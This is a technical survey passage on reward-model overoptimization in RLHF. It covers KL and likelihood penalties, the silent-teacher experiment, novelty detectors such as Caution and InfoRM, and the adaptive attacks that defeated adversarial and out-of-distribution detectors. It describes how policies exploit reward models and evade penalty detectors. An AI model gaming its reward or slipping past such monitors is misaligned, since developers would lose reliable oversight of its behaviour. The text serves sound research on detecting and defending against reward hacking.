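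Under optimization, the policy moves toward text to which $q$ assigns almost no probability. The bonus $\log(\pi_0/q)$ has no upper limit, so rare words, specialist formatting or a long quotation that only the larger model predicts well can receive a larger bonus than a good plain answer. The length bias also reverses. On the base model's own text, the bonus averages $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,q)$, which is positive, so longer responses tend to receive more of it.

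The KL penalty is also a likelihood ratio, with the current policy in place of $q$. The current policy is a better choice for this purpose because the ratio changes as the policy does, so the penalty on a response grows when the policy starts to overuse it.

Repetition checks deal with loops directly. The standard ones lower the probability of tokens that have already appeared. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali et al., 2025) found both common versions unreliable on two reasoning models. One version lowers a token's probability further each time it appears, and the model repeated a token until the penalty grew too large, then switched to repeating another. The other version still left degenerate repetition in up to about 4% of low-temperature responses. The paper's own method, based on file compression, penalizes tokens that would continue a sequence already found in the last 512 tokens.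 It removed essentially all the loops without lowering benchmark scores, and slowed generation by about half a percent at most.

Those results come from decoding, where nothing trains the model to get around the check. A policy under training could repeat a passage at intervals longer than the 512-token window, or reword it each time. Pipis and colleagues saw something close to this without any such pressure, in a response where the model repeatedly restarted its analysis, made the same mistake and reached the same contradiction. A check for exact matches could miss this kind of loop if the wording changed, and it doesn't catch empty answers.

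Another option is to search only among outputs that have some desired property. Yoshida and colleagues fixed the length of a translation and looked for the most probable output of that length. They could search only up to 12 tokens, but when the length allowed a full sentence, the results were nearly always fluent. Preventing other failures required conditions other than length, so for LLaMA-7B they used a classifier to steer an approximate search. This produced reasonable answers even though the model had not been tuned to follow instructions. As a training penalty, though, the classifier would be another learned score that the policy could exploit.

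Developers can also correct the base model's probabilities. Welleck and colleagues added a training loss of $-\log(1-p)$ for tokens that would continue a repeat, where $p$ is the probability the model gives them. Fewer than 1,500 updates substantially reduced repetition. Training the base model this way also increases the KL penalty for loops, but only for the kinds of repetition the loss covers.

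Checks for empty answers and exact repeats are still worthwhile because they are easy to run and the failures are common. The log-likelihood is more useful as a warning sign than as a reward, and unusually high values deserve as much attention as unusually low ones. To catch fluent text that the reward model overrates but that has an ordinary likelihood, a developer needs a detector that uses other information, such as the reward model's internal features.

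### Simple behavior can be cheap under a KL penalty

The KL penalty avoids the single-output optimum, but it still relies on the base model to make unwanted behavior improbable. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a base model trained by imitation can't be trusted to do so. Imitation training keeps $\mathrm{KL}(\text{demonstrator}\,\|\,\text{base})$ small, so the base model gives reasonable probability to what the demonstrators do. The penalty in RLHF limits $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{base})$. Both divergences can be tiny while the policy does something the demonstrators never would, because the base model gives that behavior a little probability.

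Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator whose prior covers every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrators act, and halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in the program that describes it. Any of these hypotheses can be modified by adding a clause under which the demonstrators pursue the reward once some event $E$ happens. The original and modified hypotheses make identical predictions until $E$ first happens, so no amount of data from before then can separate them. If the clause takes $\Delta$ bits to write, the modified hypothesis keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight.

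When $E$ does happen, the imitator therefore gives reward-seeking behavior at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ of its probability. A policy that switches to this behavior incurs roughly $\Delta$ bits of KL divergence in total, however long it continues. If $\Delta$ is 20 bits, the share is about one in a million and the total KL divergence is about 14 nats. $\Delta$ stays small if both the event and the reward are simple to describe. More training data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this benefit grows extremely slowly.

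They then looked for the same pattern in a real language model. A policy built on the Mixtral base model played a teacher in a conversation, and its reward was how positive a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. They capped the policy's total KL divergence from the base model at 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation. With the 20-nat cap, the teacher learned to say nothing, so the student also said nothing, and the empty replies received a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silences, after which the base model itself predicted more silence. With the 10-nat cap, the teacher stayed silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the base model's teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat policy and 85% with the 10-nat policy.

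Ten nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the policy had probably moved further from human behavior than its KL divergence from the base model showed. When they lengthened the conversation but kept the total KL divergence the same, the teacher was silent just as often at 10 nats and more often at 20. A low KL divergence per token therefore doesn't rule out large changes in behavior over long outputs, and developers should track the total.

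Loops incur little penalty for the same reason. Each repeat makes the next more probable, and once the base model assigns 99.9% probability to the next token of a loop, a policy that always continues the loop is penalized by only about one nat per thousand tokens.

Many of the exploits in earlier sections are also fairly likely under the base model. If the base model in Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue experiment wrote lists 8% of the time, the rate in the training data, the policy's rise to 50% could add as little as 0.6 nats of KL divergence from the base model, and writing a list every time could add as little as 2.5 nats.

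The argument has limits, some of which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. No real model is an ideal Bayesian imitator. The experiment did not test the theory's claim that policies with near-maximal reward are simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. The theorem shows that a harmful policy with a low penalty exists, but not that training will find it. A typical RLHF base model might also penalize silence more than Mixtral's base model did, because it has been tuned on demonstrations.

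There is also a guarantee on the other side. If the base model gives some behavior a probability $p$ and the policy stays within $K$ nats, the policy can show that behavior with a probability of at most

$$\frac{K+\log 2}{\log(1/p)}.$$

With a KL divergence of 10 nats, a behavior that has probability $e^{-100}$ under the base model can occur at most 11% of the time. If its probability is $e^{-10}$, the formula gives no limit. The KL penalty therefore restrains behavior that the base model finds extremely improbable, and the disagreement is about how many harmful behaviors are that improbable. The silent teacher and the lists suggest that simple harmful behaviors often are not.

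Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base model. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the set contains the true hypothesis, an action never gets more probability than the demonstrators would give it, so a KL limit measured from this model is at least as strict as one measured from the demonstrators. The probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the system asks a human for help with the remaining probability.

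No one knows how to compute this model efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of base models might be a step toward it, but hesitate to endorse one where a catastrophe is possible. Shared errors are a problem here too. If three base models assign silence probabilities of 1, 2 and 0.5 in 10,000, using the lowest raises the penalty for silence by only 0.7 nats compared with using the first model alone.

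## Building a novelty detector on the reward model's internal features

A likelihood penalty misses a fluent response that the reward model overrates if the response has an ordinary likelihood under the base model. A detector that uses the reward model's hidden states, the vectors each layer computes from the text, is more likely to catch it. The last layer turns its hidden states into the score, so the score may be unreliable when a response produces hidden states unlike those of ordinary responses.

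Caution, by Yu and colleagues, trains a small network to predict the reward model's hidden states and uses the prediction error as the novelty score. InfoRM, by Miao and colleagues, compresses the features and then measures how far a response lies from the average of ordinary responses.

### Prediction error as a novelty score

Caution adapts random network distillation, a 2018 method for encouraging exploration in reinforcement learning. The original method freezes a target network with random weights and trains a predictor network to match its outputs in situations the agent has already visited. The error stays large in new situations. Random network distillation adds this error to the agent's reward as a bonus for reaching them, while Caution subtracts it.

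Yu and colleagues also replace the random target with the first ten layers of the reward model. They sample responses from the base model to the training problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and train the predictor on up to 5,000 of them. This takes prompts but no labels. If $T$ is the reward model's hidden state and $P$ the prediction, the penalty is

$$s(x,y) = \lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2.$$

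A linear example shows why the error grows on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the target multiplies its input by a fixed matrix $W^*$, and the predictor starts from a random matrix $W_0$. Gradient training changes the predictor only in the directions spanned by the training inputs, so it ends up matching $W^*$ in those directions and stays at $W_0$ in all others. If $y_\perp$ is the part of a new input that lies outside the training directions, the error is $\lVert (W_0 - W^*)\,y_\perp\rVert^2$, which is zero for familiar inputs and grows with the size of $y_\perp$.

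Real networks generalize, so a good predictor can also reproduce the features of unfamiliar text. Predictors with the same architecture as the target had about half the reconstruction error of simplified ones, but they were worse detectors. Accuracy in best-of-512 was 78.4% to 80.2% with the same architecture and 81.3% to 82.2% with the simplified ones. Choosing the predictor with the lowest validation loss could therefore produce a worse detector.

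The choice of target mattered more. The best accuracy at 512 draws was 74.9% with a random target, compared with 81.0% with reward-model features as the target and 71.2% with no penalty.

### What caution achieved in best-of-n

The responses came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward model was a small open one trained on OpenAssistant data. Besides GSM8K, the researchers tested on MATH-500 (harder math problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks). They did not retrain the predictor for either benchmark. The table gives peak accuracy over all values of n, then accuracy at 512 draws.

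| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Detector alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removes most of the overoptimization and raises peak performance. On the other two datasets, picking the most familiar response without using the reward works best. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model's spurious preferences dominate on problems much harder than its training data, while the detector still selects responses that follow familiar patterns.

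In the researchers' example, the prompt asks for the final answer on a marked last line. The reward model ranked a long, wrong response without that line above 99.8% of the others. The detector penalized it, probably because the line was missing, and preferred a short, correct response that included the line. The researchers also say that the detector alone filters out badly formatted responses on easier problems.

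Formatting may also explain much of the result on BIG-Bench Hard. Many of its tasks are multiple choice, so random guesses would be right far more than 1.7% of the time. The responses the reward model scored highest probably often lacked a recognizable final answer, and favoring normal-looking responses would fix that without detecting any reasoning errors. A one-line format check or a majority vote among the 512 answers might work as well, but the paper's baselines include neither.

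### The weight on the detector

Yu and colleagues scale the reward and the novelty score to have mean 0 and variance 1. They write the penalized reward as $\hat r - \lambda s$, but in their experiments a weight of 1.0 means using the detector alone. The weight must therefore be a share $w$, with

$$(1-w)\,\hat r - w\,s,$$

which ranks responses in the same way as $\lambda = w/(1-w)$.

| Share $w$ | Equivalent $\lambda$ | GSM8K accuracy at 512 draws |
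|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 72.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 81.0% |
| 1.0 | detector alone | 79.8% |

Yu and colleagues found that weights of 0.6 to 0.8 work best. One passage in the paper's appendix gives the weight they used as 0.2, which would provide almost no protection, but the list of settings gives 0.8, which fits the main result of 81.1%.

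The best setting on GSM8K weights novelty four times as heavily as reward. The list of settings suggests that the researchers used the same weight on BIG-Bench Hard. If so, it was far too small there, since accuracy was twice as high with the detector alone. A less reliable reward model needs a larger novelty weight, but developers need gold labels from the new domain to measure its reliability.

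### What the theorem assumes

Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified setting. Each response is a vector drawn from a normal distribution, and the gold reward is a linear function of the vector's component in a small subspace $V$. The reward model is also linear and errs only outside $V$. The detector's training data lie entirely inside $V$.

If $\hat\theta_\perp$ is the part of the reward model's weights outside $V$, the model's error is the inner product of $\hat\theta_\perp$ and $y_\perp$, which is at most $\lVert\hat\theta_\perp\rVert\,\lVert y_\perp\rVert$. The detector's error, before squaring, is approximately $\lVert y_\perp\rVert$. A large enough penalty weight therefore makes the penalty at least as large as the reward error on every response, which is the condition for a penalized reward to be safe to maximize. The loss compared with the best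 candidate then stays below a constant. The best candidate's reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log n}$, so the relative loss goes to zero.

Without the penalty, best-of-n obtains a fixed fraction of the best candidate's gold reward. The fraction is 71% if the reward error has the same variance as the gold reward, as in the earlier example with 100 responses. The best candidate's gold reward grows with n, so the gold reward obtained never falls in this model. The theorem proves that the penalty improves on ordinary best-of-n, but in a setting without the decline in gold reward seen in the experiments.

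The assumptions also rule out cases where the reward model and the detector fail together, because they make the reward model exactly right wherever the detector's training data lie. In the experiment, the detector's training data came from the same model that wrote the overrated responses. A misleading style that appears in 1% of that model's responses would appear about 50 times among 5,000 training examples, and the predictor could learn to treat it as familiar.

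### What best-of-512 leaves untested

All the candidates came from a fixed policy, so nothing was trained against the detector. Best-of-512 moves at most about 5.2 nats from the base model, while the adapter experiments of Zhai and colleagues covered 50 nats or more. The base model writes the joint failure from the earlier example once in 10,000 responses, so the failure would be among the 512 candidates for only about 5% of prompts and could lower accuracy by at most 5 points. A trained policy could learn to write it for most prompts. Yu and colleagues expect their results to apply to safety and alignment tasks, but they tested only reasoning problems with checkable answers.

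### Distance in a compressed latent space

InfoRM changes the reward model itself. An encoder turns each response into a normal distribution over a short vector $z$, called the latent representation, and a decoder $g$ turns a sample of $z$ into a score. The version that Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) describe in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* maximizes

$$\log\sigma\big(g(z_w)-g(z_l)\big) - \kappa\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_w\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)) + \mathrm{KL}(q_l\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I))\big],$$

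where $q_w$ and $q_l$ are the distributions for the preferred and rejected responses, and $\kappa$ sets the amount of compression. Information about a response can enter $z$ only by moving its distribution away from the standard normal, which increases the KL terms. Training therefore tends to keep features that help predict raters' choices and discard the rest.

The compression did not noticeably reduce accuracy on preferences like those in the training data, and it raised accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, by 1 to 4 percentage points.

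The detector then needs only the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the latent representations of ordinary responses. Its score is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$s = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)},$$

which measures each deviation relative to how much that feature normally varies. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another of 0.1, and they are uncorrelated, a shift of 0.5 adds a distance of 0.5 along the first and 5 along the second. In a test on one model and dataset, this distance clearly separated the exploits from other responses, while Euclidean and cosine distances did not.

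Miao and colleagues also use the distance to monitor training. If the features are normally distributed, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, so they flag a response when a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time, and they track the share of responses flagged. This replaced the cluster separation index from the original method, introduced in *InfoRM* (Miao, 2024).

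Unlike the caution experiment, this one trained policies against the penalty. It used PPO and four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4 judged the responses. For Llama 2, InfoRM with the distance penalty won 39.2% of comparisons and lost 16.3% against InfoRM without it on harmlessness prompts. The difference on helpfulness prompts was small, with 28.2% wins and 24.2% losses. Against InfoRM with a KL penalty, the distance penalty version won 57.0% and lost 13.0% on helpfulness prompts, but won only 30.0% and lost 24.2% on harmlessness prompts.

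The flagged share also stayed low. Like the stable uncertainty in AdvPO training, this is weak evidence because the policy could have found exploits with ordinary features. The GPT-4 comparisons are more informative, though GPT-4 can share the reward model's errors. GPT-4 also labeled the exploits using a list of known types, such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition, so the finding that exploits are outliers applies mainly to failures that people already know to look for.

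The distance combines every latent dimension, which can hide a large change in one of them. Suppose there are 100 independent dimensions, each with variance 1, and the reward depends on only one. Ordinary responses have an average squared distance of 100, and the alarm flags values above 136. If a policy raises the rewarded feature by 5 standard deviations and leaves the others alone, the average rises to only 125, and about three-quarters of its responses pass. Comparing each dimension's average across a batch with its usual value would easily expose the change.

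### Novelty and uncertainty in the same features

For a linear reward model with zero-mean features, the Mahalanobis distance has the same form as the last-layer uncertainty that Zhang and colleagues used. Miao and colleagues use this connection to prove that their penalty is equivalent to an uncertainty penalty. The proof treats the two responses in each comparison as independent. However, they often share a topic or format, so the distance can understate uncertainty in the same way as the last-layer formula that sums over responses. The proof also assumes a linear reward model, but InfoRM's decoder is nonlinear.

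Miao and colleagues report that outliers in an ordinary reward model's features did not reliably correspond to exploits, and they conclude that their penalty works only with the compressed features. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot made with a method that distorts distances. Caution, by contrast, worked with an ordinary reward model, but on the easier task of ranking answers to the same prompt, where formatting was a strong clue. A developer using an ordinary reward model should test the detector on known failures first.

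### Errors that the features cannot show

A detector built on the reward model's features can't detect differences that those features omit. If a correct response and a wrong one have the same latent representation, they have the same Mahalanobis distance and also the same reward, because that representation is the decoder's only input. Their penalized rewards are therefore equal at any penalty weight.

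One GSM8K problem asks for the total owed on a loan, which is \$106. A response that gave the total as \$105 got a high reward but lacked the marked answer line, so the detector could penalize it. Suppose a policy learned to add the line but kept the wrong number. If the features represent step-by-step layout and formatting but not whether the arithmetic is right, the wrong response would look familiar to the detector and still get a high reward.

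Caution can partly distinguish texts with identical target features, because its predictor processes the text through its own layers and can produce different predictions and errors for each. This helps if the wrong text contains unusual wording, but changing a single digit may barely affect the prediction.

Compression can make the detector miss more. If raters could not check a type of claim, their choices would carry little information about whether such claims were true, and InfoRM's training would tend to discard information about their truth. Compression also helps the detector by removing irrelevant variation that would otherwise make good responses look novel.

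Earlier layers usually keep more detail about the text, but a target with too few layers may miss what matters to the reward. In a small test on 100 GSM8K problems, accuracy with the largest number of draws was 77% with a two-layer target and 84% with a ten-layer one. The test did not include responses written to fool the detector, so it can't show which depth is safer under optimization.

A developer can check for this problem before training by adding one error at a time to good responses, such as a wrong number or a false claim, and comparing the features before and after. If the features change no more than they do for a harmless rewording, neither the reward nor the detector is likely to catch that error. Features from a model with different pretraining and preference data may reveal it, although the earlier evidence on shared errors suggests that some errors will still go undetected.

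## What adaptive attacks have shown about detectors

Much of the evidence on how detectors hold up against a deliberate search comes from image classification. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person sees no change. Classifiers that resist such alterations proved very hard to build, so researchers tried to detect the altered images instead. Such a detector, like an uncertainty or novelty penalty, is meant to catch inputs on which another model is confidently wrong.

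### Oblivious and adaptive tests

Let $f$ be a classifier and $s$ a detector score, with a threshold $\tau$ above which the detector flags an input. Starting from an image $x$ with the true label $y$, an attacker looks for an image $x'$ such that

$$f(x') \neq y, \qquad s(x') \le \tau, \qquad d(x,x') \le \epsilon,$$

where $d$ measures the size of the change. An oblivious test leaves out the middle condition. The attacker fools the classifier, and the tester then counts how many of the resulting images the detector flags. An adaptive attack keeps the condition, so it searches only for errors that the detector accepts.

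Attackers usually turn the conditions into a single quantity to minimize,

$$d(x,x')^2 + c\,\big[\ell_f(x') + \ell_s(x')\big],$$

where $\ell_f$ is low when the classifier is wrong and $\ell_s$ is low when the detector accepts the image. The penalized reward $\hat r - \lambda s$ has a similar form, because it is highest for responses with a high score and a low penalty. Training a policy on it therefore amounts to an adaptive attack, even though nobody intends one.

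Many checks of reward-model detectors, such as Zhang and colleagues' check on a policy trained without the penalty, are closer to oblivious tests.

### Ten detectors against an informed attacker

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from seven papers, using handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). Each detector failed against an attack designed to account for it.

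Two of the detectors were neural networks trained to recognize altered images. On images of digits, they caught at least 98% of those altered by an attack that wasn't designed to evade them. An adaptive attack evaded both detectors every time, and on average it had to change the images only about 10% more.

Some detectors failed even without an adaptive attack. One that read the classifier's internal layers caught 99% of the images from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of normal images. A detector's overall accuracy can hide this trade-off between catching attacks and raising false alarms, so Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the share of attacks caught when only 1% of normal inputs are flagged.

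Another detector, which resembles a novelty penalty on a reward model's hidden states, compares an image's features in the last hidden layer with those of training images in the same class. On photographs, the detector rated the altered image as more typical than the original 80% of the time, even under the oblivious attack, which ignored the detector. On digits, the detector worked against the oblivious attack. The adaptive attack evaded it there, but only with changes nearly twice as large, which people could begin to notice.

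The detector that held up best uses dropout to create randomized versions of the classifier and flags images on which they disagree. It caught 95% of altered photographs in the oblivious test. The researchers' first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They found that their objective was badly scaled for gradient descent, so they searched instead for images that many randomized versions of the classifier would all mislabel the same way. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On photographs, it needed changes about five times as large as without the detector, but people still could not see them.

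A tester who had stopped after the first adaptive attack would have reported that the detector was fairly robust. A failed attack can mean that the search was weak, so its value as evidence depends on how much effort went into it. The successful attack targeted errors that all versions of the network shared, and a penalty on disagreement between reward models misses the same kind of error.

One detector worked because of an accident in the data. It flagged images that made unusual use of minor principal components, the directions in which normal images vary least. In the digit dataset, those directions mostly correspond to pixels near the border, which are almost always black, and the oblivious attack had changed those pixels. An attack restricted to the main components evaded the detector. Yu and colleagues' detector probably penalized a missing answer line, which may be a similar clue.

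Keeping the detector secret gave little protection. Carlini and Wagner split the digit data in half, trained the defender's detector on one half and the attacker's copy on the other, and attacked the copy. The resulting images fooled the defender's system 98% of the time. A second detector held back to audit the policy should therefore differ from the first in its pretraining, as with held-out reward models.

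### Attacks that start from unfamiliar inputs

Those attacks started from normal images. Attacks that start from unfamiliar inputs are a closer comparison, because a policy can also write text unlike anything in the reference data. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) took images that belonged to none of a classifier's classes and altered them until the classifier confidently assigned them to a chosen class.

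One study tested two out-of-distribution detectors for CIFAR-10 classifiers, each set to accept 95% of normal images. ODIN, which flags images when the classifier's rescaled confidence is low, caught more than 78% of the unaltered outliers. After an attack changed each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels, ODIN missed between 97.4% and 99.8% of the outliers from four image collections. A detector that relies on the classifier's confidence adds no separate obstacle, because an attack that makes the classifier confident also gets past the detector.

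The other detector was paired with a classifier trained to give low confidence on outliers. The detector missed at most 47.5% of the attacked images, and its miss rate did not approach 100% even when the researchers removed the limit on pixel changes. They suspect that the network's gradients gave the attack too little useful information, in which case a better search could raise the miss rate. They also attacked MagNet, which detects altered images rather than unfamiliar ones, and got images classified as their chosen class up to 97.3% of the time.

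Robustness to attacks that started from normal images did not extend to attacks that started elsewhere. One classifier had been adversarially trained, meaning that its developers trained it on attacked versions of its training images. Attacks on it succeeded 22.9% of the time when they started from CIFAR-10 photographs and 87.9% when they started from random noise. Testing a reward model and its detector only on perturbed versions of good responses could likewise make them look much safer than they are.

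### Adversarial training as a remedy

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, used a far smaller attack, changing each pixel by one brightness level. Their remedy, ALOE, trains the classifier on attacked versions of both familiar images and outliers. The table gives the share of outliers each detector missed, before and after the attack, when it accepted 95% of familiar images.

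| Detector | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.3%, 100% | 31.0%, 89.8% | 53.8%, 95.8% |
| ODIN, classifier trained on ordinary outliers | 0.02%, 14.1% | 4.2%, 99.0% | 47.6%, 99.5% |
| ODIN, classifier trained with ALOE | 0.01%, 0.7% | 4.5%, 41.6% | 58.5%, 88.5% |

The Mahalanobis distance, which InfoRM uses on its compressed features, failed against this attack on all three datasets. But these figures probably overstate the danger for reward learning, because the attack also altered familiar images to look unfamiliar. That forces a more lenient threshold, and a policy gains nothing by making good responses look novel.

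Adversarial training worked well for traffic signs, a narrow and uniform class of images. It helped much less on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and made the detector worse at detecting unattacked outliers there. Open-ended writing is more varied than either, so adversarial training is likely to help more for a narrow task than for a general assistant.

Training on attacked outliers was necessary. On CIFAR-10, a detector based on plain classifier confidence missed 98.4% of attacked outliers when it was trained only on attacked familiar images. Adding ordinary outliers to the training data lowered this to 88.9%, and attacking those outliers too lowered it to 54.0%.

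Sehwag and colleagues found that training on a small number of outliers, perturbed by attacks, could make later attacks much less successful. Adding 5,000 ImageNet pictures to adversarial training reduced the success rate of attacks starting from ImageNet from 44.9% to 7.4%. Training on 5,000 pictures from a different collection reduced it to 15.8%. The benefit extended to images from other sources, but they caution that achieving robustness to all possible outliers remains the main difficulty.

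Researchers were still working on the problem in 2025 and 2026. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites evidence that attacks on familiar and unfamiliar data still significantly degrade detection, and proposes a form of adversarial training that makes the loss change less abruptly around each input. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) uses smoothing.

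### Why detection is about as hard as classification

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that any robust detector can be used to construct a classifier that resists changes half as large as those the detector handles. A detector only has to notice that something is wrong with an image, but the proof shows that this is closer in difficulty to labeling the image correctly than it seems.

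Here a detector means a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly, and either labels correctly or rejects every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The new classifier has to label every image, including an altered image $\hat x$ that lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. It works as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If the detector gives a label, output that label.
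2. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and output the label of that image.

The search always finds something, because $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. Suppose the search finds some other accepted image $x'$. By the triangle inequality,

$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

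The detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$, so any label it gives to $x'$ is correct. The new classifier is therefore right on every image within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The reverse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$, a detector can reject any image that has a differently labeled neighbor within $\epsilon/2$. If this detector accepted a wrong label for an image up to $\epsilon$ away from $x$, the point halfway between that image and $x$ would have both the right label and the wrong one, which is impossible.

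Tramèr uses the construction to check published claims. One detector's reported results on CIFAR-10 imply that it handles at least 75% of images correctly under changes of size 2.9. A classifier built from it would be 75% accurate under changes of size 1.45, compared with 30% for the best known classifier. Of the 14 published detectors he examined, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. The detectors' developers had mostly tested them on fixed attacks.

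Another detector's developers reported that it missed at most 5% of attacks in an adaptive test on digits. But the test allowed changes larger than the typical distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could have substituted a real image of another digit, which no detector should flag, so the test's search for attacks must have been weak.

The theorem doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible, or that any of the 12 claims is false. The constructed classifier has to search a huge set of images for each prediction, which makes it far too slow to use. One could argue that such a slow classifier might well be more robust than existing ones. Tramèr replies that it needs no more training data than the detector did, and that a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power does. His evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.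 Stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors, as one would expect from the comparison.

The theorem is harder to apply to text. It covers altered versions of familiar inputs, but not responses that were unfamiliar from the start. It also assumes that every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$ has the same correct label. Edit distance between texts obeys the triangle inequality, but it can violate this assumption because changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

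When every response is either right or wrong, a near-perfect detector of reward errors is at least as hard to build as a near-perfect reward model. If a detector flagged exactly the verdicts that a reward model got wrong, the developer could reverse those verdicts and have a perfect reward model. A detector that also flags many correct verdicts can still be useful as a penalty, but it will discourage some good responses.

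### Detectors with guarantees

A failed attack doesn't rule out a better one, so some researchers calculate a limit that no attack can exceed. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) calculate an upper limit on a classifier's confidence anywhere within a small distance of an outlier.

Their method follows ranges of values through the network. If every pixel can change by up to $\epsilon$, each input becomes an interval, and each layer turns its input intervals into output intervals. Suppose a unit computes $2a-3b$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its highest possible value is $2(0.6)-3(0.1)=0.9$, and its lowest is $2(0.4)-3(0.3)=-0.1$. Repeating this layer by layer gives an upper limit on the final confidence, and training lowers that limit on a large set of outliers.

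The limit is valid but can be loose. If two units both equal $a$, their difference is always zero, but the interval calculation treats them as independent and allows any difference from −0.2 to 0.2. This looseness builds up with depth, so the method works only with fairly shallow networks.

On CIFAR-10, the guarantee of low confidence covers changes of up to 0.01 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, which are hardly visible. For any image that close to one photograph of a chimpanzee, the classifier's confidence stays below 22.7% for every class, where 10% would mean complete uncertainty. Training for a guarantee on every outlier also made the classifier less confident on familiar images, because some outliers look much like them. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore apply the loss that enforces the guarantee only to the easier outliers, such as the easiest 80%.

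Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein initially described their method's loss of classification accuracy as small. A year later, in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (2021), they put its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 91%, which they called far below the best available, and said that it did not scale to larger tasks such as ImageNet.

Their new method leaves the classifier free to use any architecture and certifies a separate, simpler network that estimates the probability $q$ that an image is familiar. With $K$ classes, the combined system uses the classifier's prediction with weight $q$ and a uniform guess with weight $1-q$. If $\bar q$ is the highest value that $q$ can reach near an outlier, the confidence there is at most

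$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar q.$$

With ten classes and $\bar q = 0.2$, the limit is 28%, however badly an attack fools the main classifier. Meinke and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy. They also used better-adapted attacks to break two earlier defenses that lacked guarantees.

Both methods guarantee a limit only within a small region around a particular outlier. The limit may not be low for a new kind of outlier, and neither method protects against alterations to familiar images. A similar guarantee for text might cover every replacement of a few words in a given response, but the policy could write a completely different response. Certifying a detector for reward learning would require a limit over all the text the policy might plausibly produce, which none of these methods provides.

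### How far the results apply to reward learning

These attacks targeted image classifiers, and their success rates don't predict how often a policy will evade a penalty. The differences between the two settings partly offset each other, since some make evasion easier and others make it harder.

| | Attack on an image detector | Policy trained against a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed changes | Usually small changes to a given image | Any text, though a KL penalty discourages text that the base model finds improbable |
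| Information | Often full access, including gradients | Usually only the penalized scores of sampled responses |
| Goal | A wrong label, often a chosen one | A high average penalized reward |
| Scope | One image at a time | Habits that work across many prompts |
| Defender's reply | Usually none during the attack | Stop the run, change the penalty or retrain the detector |

Evasion is easier when a policy can write any text. Most image attacks succeeded even though their changes had to be invisible, while a policy can change the length, format, wording and content of its response. The KL penalty is the closest equivalent to the limit on image changes, but it constrains the policy's overall distribution rather than each response. Cohen and colleagues' experiment with the silent teacher showed that behavior can change a lot while the KL divergence stays small.

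Evasion is harder without gradients, but still possible. Sehwag and colleagues attacked a commercial content-moderation service using only the scores it returned. They got all 30 of the harmless images they tried classified as each of four objectionable types, with about 3,000 queries on average. By comparison, a training run with 1,000 updates of 256 responses each receives 256,000 penalized scores. However, an image attacker can estimate a useful direction by testing many tiny pixel changes, whereas a policy learns only from the responses it samples.

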